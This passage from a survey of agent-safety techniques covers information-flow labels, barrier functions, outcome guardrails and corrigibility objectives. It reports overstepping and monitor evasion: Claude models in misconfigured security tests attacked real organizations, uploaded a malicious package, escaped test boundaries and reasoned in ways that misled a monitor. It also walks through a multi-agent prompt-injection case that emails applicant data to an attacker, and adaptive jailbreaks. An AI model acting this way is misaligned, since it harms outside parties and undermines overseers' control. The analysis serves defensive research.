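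FIDES lets the planner open a variable but then applies a stricter label, whereas CaMeL's planner has to anticipate what the data might contain. It can write a program with branches, such as one for a canceled meeting, but an attacker may then influence which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. The study adapted CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where plans need many more branches. With the adapted design, larger commercial models kept at most 57 percent of their usual performance.

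*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) notes that CaMeL's tags can express requirements that a simple order of labels can't, but that the guarantee then depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program had already been written, so it carried on with the wrong data.

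The study also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. Three agents took part, each protected by CaMeL:

1. The database agent returned the records, including the hidden instruction, without its planner reading them.
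2. The coordinating agent had the records summarized and put the summary into a request to the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted, because requests normally come from its user. Its planner read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

Each agent had followed its own plan, but the label disappeared when the text passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with a version called multi-CaMeL, in which agents exchange instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The change lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points, or by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

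On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Even without protection, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5 percent. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt had some success against every leading model.

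They ran these tests without any policies on data, so only the fixed plans and separate channels were active. They also acknowledge a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value labeled trusted even when it depends on an untrusted condition. The proof for multi-CaMeL assumes that the interpreter tracks such dependencies correctly.

### Labels only tighten

The join rule causes a problem that gets worse as a run gets longer. A context's label can become more restrictive but never less so, because nothing the agent reads later removes what it has already read.

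*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of a data-analysis agent that reads public documents and product prices, then looks up employees' salaries. The lookup is allowed, but it permanently raises the session's label to "confidential". When the agent later tries to upload a file to the cloud, the software blocks the upload and ends the session.

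Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that if an action is blocked because its context is not trusted enough or has too few permitted readers, no further reading can unblock it. They also prove that the label recording these two properties can tighten only finitely many times. With ten possible readers and two levels of trust, the limit is 11. After the 11th tightening, the context is untrusted and nobody may receive anything the agent writes. An agent could reach that state early in a run of 1,000 steps and spend the rest unable to pay anyone or send a message.

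Labels often become stricter without good reason, since an agent may read a document without using it. In tests reported in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES flagged 94 of 140 cases in which no information had passed from the source to the action. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data had influenced an action only indirectly. The paper promotes a rival tool, NeuroTaint, and uses test cases built for the study, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

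More detailed labels would help, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that they are hard to apply because a language model processes its context as one stream of tokens that may mix many sources. Ordinary programs, by contrast, keep data in separate variables. Designers have more control over stored data. In *AgentKernel*, for example, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a memory in which each item has its own label.

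Another option is to divide the work among several agents, so that a sensitive document affects only the context of the agent that reads it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much this helps by simulating thousands of tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without using a language model. They defined loss as the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in a context that already contained it.

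The loss depended on how the agents were connected. If two agents could communicate only through a third, the third agent's label tightened too. With five working agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, the share of calls that became sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through one coordinator than when the agents were connected directly. This extra loss grew with task length. Using more agents lowered the total loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But more agents meant more connections to monitor, and even the best arrangement left some loss. Gregory and colleagues conclude that some labels have to be lowered. They leave tests with real agents to future work.

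The problem can also extend beyond a single run, because many agents keep a memory. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that reads an invoice on Monday and is told on Tuesday to pay it. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the attack has no effect until the agent pays on Tuesday. Their system, SPA, stores the label with the data and restores it when the agent uses the data again, so it would block the payment. FIDES, as tested, would have allowed the payment if the planner had passed the account number in a variable, because its payment rule ignored the labels of the amount and the recipient.

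On AgentDojo, enforcing SPA's stricter rule cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. On a version with several connected requests, the share fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent, while only 0.2 percent of attacks succeeded. Completion fell mainly because many legitimate tasks depend on outside information, such as a genuine supplier's account number in an email.

### Who may lower a label

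If a label is too strict to allow an action the user wants, a person or program has to grant an exception. Each exception restores some usefulness, but makes the guarantee depend on the person or program that grants it.

A person can approve a single action or endorse the data behind it. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email as untrusted, the user has to approve all ten actions, whereas endorsing the email as trusted takes one decision. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, so if the user overlooks a hostile instruction, the software will treat the resulting actions as trusted, and no later check on the context will stop them. Approving each action limits the damage from a single mistake, but Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who face frequent requests start approving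 them without much thought.

The researchers' own system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so that it can avoid opening data unnecessarily and choose when to ask for an endorsement. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed a total of 19.2 approvals on average across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 percent against 75.7 percent). With o3-mini and no approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of tasks and FIDES 50.1 percent. A basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed only 24.3 percent without approvals. No people took part in these tests; the researchers assumed that a user would approve every necessary step, so the results don't show how often real users would approve an attack.

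APPA allows narrower exceptions. Each approval applies to one exact tool call and leaves the label unchanged, so the next call needs its own approval. A person, a fixed rule or another language model can give the approval, within limits set in advance. APPA can also run a registered program that removes secrets from a text and gives the cleaned version a less restrictive label. The guarantee then depends on that program removing every secret.

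It is often better to prevent the label from tightening in the first place. In APPA, an agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read an untrusted document. Only the copy's label tightens. The copy can return only a value from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "reject", and the software then discards the copy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a similar design in which the helper can still use tools, subject to its own stricter label. In tests of APPA, agents achieved 64.2 to 91 percent of the possible utility, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. But a copy that has read a hostile document may return "approve" when it should return "reject". Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let the system's designers decide whether the copy's answer counts as trusted.

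### Errors and harms that labels permit

Information-flow control can't protect data that nobody has labeled. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested a guard that tracked sensitive data in an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The guard reduced the share of runs with unsafe writes from 40.1 to 4.7 percent. All the remaining cases involved web pages fetched through a tool whose results the guard didn't label.

Correct labels don't prevent mistakes either. Kolluri and colleagues say that these defenses can replace human approval as protection against attacks, but not against a model that misunderstands its task or invents facts. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner under FIDES saw the trusted amounts and dates but did not open the untrusted descriptions. It judged a transaction suspicious only because the amount was large, and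 changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, but the agent had guessed, and the policy would have allowed the same action if the guess had been wrong.

Permitted content can also be harmful. In the project-email example, the hostile email could make the second model write an empty or misleading summary, and FIDES would still send it to the manager. One AgentDojo attack is meant to make a travel agent recommend a particular place as "incredibly gorgeous". FIDES doesn't block this, because the attack changes only the text of the answer and reveals no private data. The answer does keep its "untrusted" label, so an application could show the user a warning or withhold the text. Requiring trusted content everywhere would stop such attacks, but it would also prevent a travel agent from passing on hotel reviews.

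## Barrier functions and other constraints inside the model

Labels can keep private data from the wrong reader, but they don't show whether a permitted answer is harmful. Ordinary code can't determine this either, because no exact test for harmful content exists. Some researchers have therefore placed constraints inside the model, on the numbers it computes while it writes. Many of these constraints use barrier functions, a tool from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines such as aircraft and robots within safe limits.

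### A limit on how fast the safety margin can shrink

A barrier function B turns the state of a system into a number that is non-negative if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. For a robot arm, B could be the distance from the gripper to the nearest obstacle, minus one centimeter of clearance. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, give the condition that each step must meet:

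B(next) ≥ (1 − g) × B(now)

Here g is a number between 0 and 1. If B(now) is non-negative, the right side is too, and so is B(next). By induction, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

The condition also guarantees that after t steps, B is at least (1 − g)^t times its starting value. If B starts at 100 and g is 0.1, B is at least 90 after one step, 81 after two and about 35 after ten. After 100 steps the lower bound is only about 0.003, but it never falls below zero.

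If g is 1, the next state only has to be safe. For the office agent's payment tool, B is the balance and g is 1, so the agent may spend the whole balance at once. If g were 0.1, the agent could spend at most a tenth of the remaining balance per step, such as 50 dollars in the first step and 45 in the second. A moving machine often needs this gradual approach to its limit because it can't stop instantly, but a budget doesn't.

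### What the proof needs

To use this proof, a designer has to know which states are safe and predict the next state for each action. Every safe state must also have an action that meets the condition, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose B is a car's distance from a wall. At 10 meters B is positive, but a car approaching at 20 meters per second and braking at 8 meters per second squared needs 25 meters to stop, so no action can prevent the crash. The designer has to subtract the stopping distance from B, so that this state counts as unsafe and the car brakes earlier. As with the office agent's customer data, the original rule is too weak to prove by induction, and the designer needs a stricter one.

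English and colleagues tested barrier functions on a simulated robot arm. A neural network controls the arm using camera images and written instructions, planning ten moves at a time and refining each plan in several rounds. After every round, software checks all ten predicted positions and makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. The network then continues from the corrected plan. An earlier method, AEGIS, corrects one finished action at a time.

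| Method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| AEGIS, one action at a time | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| Barrier on the whole plan | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

Checking one action at a time can leave a robot arm stuck in front of an obstacle or force a large last-minute correction. Checking the whole plan lets the arm start its detour earlier, which helped most on long tasks.

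Even so, about 17 percent of runs ended in a collision, although the software received exact obstacle positions from the simulator. The barrier covered only the gripper, so it couldn't stop the rest of the arm from hitting something. It also treated the gripper as a simple ellipsoid, which may have underestimated the clearance some objects required. The proof concerned the value of B, which left out some of the ways the arm could collide.

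Predictions of the next state are rarely exact, but a barrier can tolerate errors of limited size. If the prediction of B is wrong by at most m at each step, the condition becomes B(next) ≥ (1 − g) × B(now) − m, and B can fall no lower than −m/g. With g = 0.1 and m = 0.5, that limit is −5. A designer who treats every state within 5 units of the boundary as unsafe therefore still has a guarantee for any number of steps.

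Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, study when a guarantee carries over from a compressed description of a system to the system itself. For the guarantee to carry over, the compressed model's error has to stay below a fixed limit at every state in the region, not just on average. They also point out that a barrier learned from data still has to be verified, which takes a lot of computation for complex systems.

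When a language model helps control a machine, the usual advice is that proofs about the system's behavior shouldn't depend on the language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, recommends that a conventional controller with proven properties run the machine. The language model only occasionally adjusts the controller's targets, and a filter checks each adjustment. This arrangement doesn't help if the danger is in the text itself, because nobody has an equation for how a conversation develops.

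### Barriers learned from hidden states

Ramnauth and colleagues describe today's safety classifiers as coarse approximations of safe sets, with no mechanism to keep a conversation inside the set from one turn to the next. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, attempt to provide such a mechanism within a single response. Their method, BarrierSteer, works on a model's hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next:

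1. The researchers run the model on harmful and harmless examples and record the hidden state at layer 20 for every token. All tokens of a harmful response get the label "unsafe", even if its first sentences are innocent.
2. They train small neural networks as barriers, which should give non-negative values for safe hidden states and negative values for unsafe ones. A formula combines several barriers into one that is non-negative only if all of them are.
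3. When the model answers a user, software computes the barrier at each token. If the value is negative, the software makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies the barrier condition, and the model continues from there.

A formula gives the correction directly, so each corrected token takes 2.4 milliseconds on a small model. An earlier method that searches for each correction took 191 milliseconds.

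Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer against attacks that try to make a model produce harmful text. Nine of the attack methods had also supplied training data, but the harmful requests in the test were new. A tenth method, the adaptive attack, adjusts its prompts to the defended model and was not in the training data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | Nine known attacks | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack | With BarrierSteer |
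|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

BarrierSteer nearly stopped known attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against Gemma more than half the time. At 100 times the normal correction strength, the adaptive attack's success rate against Qwen2 fell from 24.8 to 2.7 percent. But the model refused 77 percent of harmless requests, up from 29 percent, and its score on a general-knowledge test dropped from 56 to 38 percent. Even at normal strength, Qwen2 scored 13 percent on school mathematics, compared with 25 percent without BarrierSteer. The other three models lost little or nothing on either test.

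BarrierSteer includes a theorem that a hidden state in the learned safe set stays there and one outside the set moves back towards it. The proof assumes that the next hidden state is the current one plus a change the software chooses, but a real language model computes it from the next token and the whole context. Tran and colleagues therefore rely on this simplification for only one step at a time and check the barrier again at every token. The proof supports each correction but doesn't extend by induction to a whole response.

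The return to the safe set can also be slow. At normal strength, the theorem ensures only that a violation shrinks by about 1 percent per token, so half of it could remain after 69 tokens.

Tran and colleagues say that their guarantees apply to hidden states, not to the text a user reads, and hold only if the learned barrier captures the intended safety property. Their tests concern harmful text, not long series of agent actions. No one has tested whether a barrier on hidden states could stop an agent from, for example, emailing a customer's file at step 400.

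A hidden state can also satisfy a barrier but be so close to the boundary that a small error would make it unsafe. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a filter that keeps a fixed distance from the boundary of toxic text, and calculated how large a disturbance this margin can absorb. So far they have tested the filter only in simulations on a small model.

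### Constraints built into a language model's layers

Two projects from 2026 come closer to the conservation layers of physical simulators, because they change the model's own computation. The first, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), concerns drift in conversations. The researchers had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and compared the models' hidden states with those during normal behavior. They found a direction in these states, the Assistant Axis, that measures how close a model is to its usual role as a helpful assistant.

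In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end while they helped with coding and writing. They moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. A model's position depended much more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position, so this kind of drift is not mainly a buildup of small errors.

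Lu and colleagues stabilized the models with activation capping, which sets a minimum position along the axis. If the minimum is 10 and the current position is 7, the software adds 3 along the axis and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. This is a hard constraint because no prompt can push the position below 10 at that layer. The researchers applied it at 8 of Qwen3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers.

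They tested the method on 1,100 prompts that asked the models to play characters likely to give harmful answers. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Without capping, however, the models had answered at least 65 percent of such prompts harmfully, so roughly a quarter or more of the prompts still drew harmful answers even though the constraint held every time. Distance from the assistant role is only loosely related to harm. A model playing an angel is about as far from that role as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Similarly, the simulated gas could have exactly the right total charge but have it in the wrong places.

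In the second project, *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) split the small model Llama 3.2 1B in the middle and inserted an explicit switch, a "safety bit" that is either 1 or 0. A classifier inside the model sets the bit after reading the prompt. The researchers then trained the upper layers on pairs of examples with the same prompt, one with the bit set to 1 and a helpful answer, the other with the bit set to 0 and a refusal.

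| | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit fixed at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the classifier | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The switch worked well when the researchers set it by hand, and attacks succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time in tests. But when the classifier set it, the model refused two thirds of harmless requests. The link between the bit and the answer is also learned, so although the upper layers refused every request in this test when the bit was 0, nothing in their structure makes a harmful answer impossible. Because the bit stays fixed for the whole response, it can't be updated when harm appears only later in the text.

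In both designs, the structure guarantees the value of an internal number, but the connection between that number and harmful behavior comes from training. A softmax layer needs no learned connection, because its structure directly fixes the quantity the designer wanted to control, the sum of the probabilities.

### Guardrails that learn from outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines safety by what happens in the world instead of by the text a model produces. A driving agent fails if it collides with something or leaves the road, and a shopping agent fails if its cart exceeds the user's budget at checkout. Each state has a margin, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in the budget.

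The current margin is not enough, as the car near the wall showed. Pandya and colleagues therefore use a safety value V, which is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does everything it can to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. In the simplest case, V follows from working backward:

V(now) = the highest value, over all actions, of min(margin at the next step, V(next))

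Suppose braking leaves a margin of 6 meters at the next step but at best 2 meters later, while swerving leaves 4 meters and then at best 3. Braking scores 2 and swerving scores 3, so swerving is safer, although it brings the car closer to the obstacle at first.

Exact values are infeasible to compute for most agents, so ReGuard uses a small language model trained by trial and error in a simulator to estimate them. Its monitor estimates the value of each action the agent proposes, and its fallback policy chooses a safer action if the estimate is too low. ReGuard needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so it can protect different models without being retrained for each.

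The fallback policy matters because refusing to act is not always safe. A car keeps moving if its driver stops responding. In the driving tests, Pandya and colleagues also trained a version of LlamaGuard, a common type of safety classifier, to recognize actions that would cause an immediate crash. Its warnings often came too late to prevent the crash because it had not learned to recognize the earlier actions that made the crash inevitable.

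The table shows how well several systems drove through obstacles when they controlled the car themselves.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Policy trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Policy with exact positions instead of a text description | 85.2% | 13.2% |

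ReGuard did far better than the other systems that had only text, but it still failed in almost a fifth of runs. Its monitor correctly identified 99 percent of the actions after which the fallback policy kept the car safe, but only 56 percent of the actions after which the policy failed to do so. The monitor overestimated how often the fallback policy could rescue the car.

In the shopping test, the budget was 50 dollars and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. Llama 3.1 8B removed cheap items first, which lowered the total but used up its removals while the expensive items stayed in the cart. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the small model it was built from succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems reliably. A payment tool that refused any order above 50 dollars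 would have kept to the budget in all eight cases, although the user might have received nothing.

In a third test, the guardrail could only advise the driver, who was simulated by another language model. The researchers told the guardrail the correct maneuver, so it only had to persuade the driver. Its advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent.

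Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably labels outcomes as safe or unsafe. Such simulators exist for driving and shopping carts but not for most office work. A guardrail trained for one definition of safety also doesn't automatically transfer to another.

### Why a learned check depends on the horizon

Suppose an agent proposes a fatal action at one step in 100, and a learned check misses one in 100 of these. The chance of disaster is then 1 in 10,000 per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 10,000, so the guarantee again depends on the horizon, unlike the one provided by the office agent's spending limit.

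Widening the safety margin helps only when errors are small. The margin of 5 in the earlier example works because no prediction is wrong by more than 0.5. A learned check may be accurate on almost all inputs but completely wrong on a few unusual ones, and a modest margin won't cover those mistakes.

A learned check's misses are also unlikely to be independent, because it tends to miss the same inputs every time. An agent that never encounters those inputs could run safely for years, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it. The adaptive attacks on BarrierSteer suggest that attackers can often find one.

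*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its method uses records of earlier runs to build a filter that keeps the chance of an unsafe outcome below a chosen ceiling. The certificate covers every agent that acts through the filter, so changing the language model doesn't require a new analysis. But the certificate applies only to a task of limited length and at a chosen level of statistical confidence, so the risk can still add up over many tasks.

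### Ranking shutdown above the task

Another approach puts the constraint into the objective that an agent maximizes. An agent with a single reward has a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expects more reward from continuing. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design for agents that are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown. The agent receives five separate scores, in order of priority:

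1. It waits for human approval before it acts.
2. It keeps its off switch working.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids actions that close off future options.
5. It does its task well.

Each score has a weight, and the weights differ so much that no success further down the list can make up for a failure at the top. With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, for example, acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 14 points. The agent could gain at most 13 points in return: 8 for truthfulness, 3 for preserving options and 2 for the task. It therefore always scores higher by waiting.

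Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent that maximizes this total exactly will wait for approval, leave the off switch alone and tell the truth. But it also asks for approval before every action. In a run of hundreds of steps, people may start to approve requests without much thought, as Kolluri and colleagues warned about information-flow systems. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility doesn't ensure good results, since an overseer who approves everything will approve harmful actions too.

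For T steps, the theorem limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step:

chance of a violation ≤ E × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

The discount γ is a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. C is a constant that shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. E equals the planning error plus four times the scoring error divided by 1 − γ. The planning error is how far the agent falls short of the best possible total, and the scoring error is how much the learned scores differ from the true ones.

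If both errors are zero, the chance of a violation is zero for any number of steps, as with an exact invariant. Otherwise the bound grows quickly with the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the sum in parentheses is about 171 after 100 steps and 2.3 million after 1,000. Keeping the bound below 1 percent over 1,000 steps would require E × C to be less than about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

The theorem also requires each gap between the weights to be larger than anything the agent could gain later by breaking a rule now. This is possible only if future rewards count for very little. Nayebi gives 1/3 as the highest workable discount γ, but the theorem's conditions imply that γ must be below 1/9. This is because one of the gaps is always smaller than the fourth weight but must exceed 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight. With γ = 0.05, which can meet the conditions, the sum in parentheses already reaches 168,421 after five steps.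 For higher discounts, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards (cutting off extreme values) but doesn't show that this would preserve the gaps between the weights.

The theorem also covers the gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent commits none of the listed violations, the upper bound on the chance that this loss exceeds 0.5 within 100 steps is 99.9 percent, which rules out almost nothing.

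The limit on scoring error is the hardest assumption to satisfy in practice. The theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history, although the paper's summary refers to an average error. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with automatic fact checks and task performance with the usual human ratings. These measures can be accurate on average but badly wrong in situations the training data didn't cover. Nayebi considers this the main remaining problem. The paper includes no experiments with a working agent.

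The design also has to keep working when the agent is changed. Nayebi requires every copy or helper that the agent creates to inherit the same five scores, but an attacker could rewrite the scores. No algorithm can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules, but Nayebi argues that it is feasible to check a limited number of steps by simulating the agent repeatedly. But the test in the proof accepts any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 25 percent, so an agent that broke the rules in a tenth of its runs could pass.

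## Where the comparison with physics fails

Conservation laws help simulators partly because simulations meet conditions that an agent's work doesn't. The simulated system obeys the law, and software can compute the conserved quantity from the state. Nothing outside the state interferes, and the simulator has no task it could finish sooner by getting around the constraint. Each of these differences weakens the comparison, though some matter less than they seem to at first.

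### No law of nature makes an agent safe

In the reservoir example, the true outflows sum to 10, so a layer that makes the predictions sum to 10 can exclude only wrong predictions. Rules for agents also exclude right actions. For example, the rule that stops the office agent from emailing outsiders after it has read customer data also stops it from emailing an order for toner. The owner has to judge whether preventing leaks is worth losing such orders.

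Natural laws also keep applying when conditions change. *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a river simulator built from fixed rules and equations, with parameters fitted to data and each predicted state projected onto the permitted ones. During a calm month in the Potomac River basin, the simulator did no better than a forecast that the flow would stay the same. Over 254 days that included extreme floods, its typical error for forecasts 90 minutes ahead was 108 cubic feet per second, while the errors of the no-change forecast and several neural networks rose to between 892 and 3,007. The equations still described the river during a flood, although the projection didn't guarantee this accuracy. A company's rules may not suit an emergency. A 500-dollar limit that works all year could stop the office agent from paying a plumber while the office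 floods.

The best reply is that a rule for an agent doesn't have to be true beforehand, because enforcement makes it true. When the payment tool blocks a payment, the money stays in the account, whereas a simulator's output layer can correct a prediction without changing the real river. A built-in law can misdescribe a physical system, as it did in the gravity experiments when the force followed a different law. A working payment limit can't be wrong in that way about how much the agent will spend. It can still be a bad limit, and no fact of nature determines what a good one is.

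### Harm is often missing from the records

Energy depends only on a system's state, but harm can also depend on facts that the state doesn't include. A payment of 95 dollars to a new supplier may settle a genuine invoice or a forged one, and the payment tool's records could be identical in both cases. This is one reason "do no harm" can't be written as an invariant.

Designers usually enforce a written policy instead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that an enforced policy may not capture what users intended, and calls checking this an open research problem. Automatically translating ordinary language into formal rules doesn't solve it yet. In the 38 studies covered by *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, translation methods mostly produced well-formed rules, but these often didn't have the intended meaning.

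However, software can limit some harms without recognizing them. The 500-dollar limit caps the money lost to forged invoices even if nobody can tell which invoices are forged. An agent that can only read files can't delete the wrong one. This works whenever the harm can't exceed some quantity that the software controls. It doesn't work for an email, which costs nothing to send and can ruin a business relationship.

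The same problem is milder in physics. The three-body network conserved an inaccurate learned energy, but physicists know the true formula and could measure the error. A learned formula for harm can't be tested this way because nobody has a true one to compare it with.

### The world outside the recorded state

The simulated gas sat between two walls that no particle could cross. An agent works among people, software and other agents, and its recorded state leaves out most of what they know and do. An invariant can still hold if its proof covers any outside input, as the proof for the payment tool does, but many other guarantees depend on an assumption about the agent's surroundings.

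One such assumption failed in four incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models were taking security tests in which they had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in test environments built by an outside company gave them access, and they broke into the systems of real organizations. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

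Even the records of which tests had internet access were incomplete. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs before it disclosed the first three incidents on July 30, but it missed a group of runs that had access. In August it found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It withdrew that account in September after a closer analysis, and now attributes the attacks to two kinds of misaligned behavior: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task even when that could cause harm.

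The models differed in how they behaved:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns that contained clues that it had no authorization.
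- An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized that the systems were real. In most reruns, however, it continued.

Such conduct can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

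Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Closing the network connection would therefore have been enough to prevent them, however badly the models behaved. But the prompts only described this boundary and could not enforce it.

A designer can respond by checking the assumptions while the agent is running. Bensalem and colleagues propose that developers specify the conditions under which a guarantee was derived, and that a separate layer compare current information with them. If the conditions no longer hold, the layer restricts the agent or hands control to a person. It can also limit how long the agent may run before the next check. In a test environment, one check could be to try to reach the internet from inside and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

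The resulting guarantee is a probability. If three layers check the plan, the surroundings and the execution, and each fails in at most 1 percent of runs, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3 percent, even if their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these failure rates is an open problem, because the steps of an agent's run aren't independent and conditions change after deployment.

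### Agents can search for what a constraint leaves out

A simulator gains nothing by producing a forbidden state, but an agent with a task may try something else when a constraint blocks its first plan, and it may find a route that the designer overlooked. It doesn't need a hostile aim to do this. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

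The tendency varies greatly between models. Anthropic simulated software tasks that tempted models to get past the boundary of their test environment. Claude Mythos 5 attempted this in 59 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Training evidently makes a large difference. But in another scenario, based on the real incidents, Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in 33 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for Claude Mythos 5. These rates may overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the test software tried to provoke bad behavior and the models were right when they concluded the setting was simulated.

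An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic replayed the Claude Mythos 5 incident through a language-model monitor, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Ordinary code that checks an address against a list of permitted addresses doesn't have this weakness.

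In the gravity experiments, training similarly routed much of the force through an unconstrained path beside the built-in law. But training ends before anyone uses the simulator, so researchers can inspect the finished network and close that path. An agent can keep searching for ways around its constraints during the run, in situations its designers never examined.

The strongest reply is that a proof that doesn't depend on the model, like the payment tool's, already covers an agent that searches. Searching helps the agent only if it can take a step the proof omits, such as paying with a saved card number. Designers can reduce this risk by blocking everything they haven't explicitly allowed.

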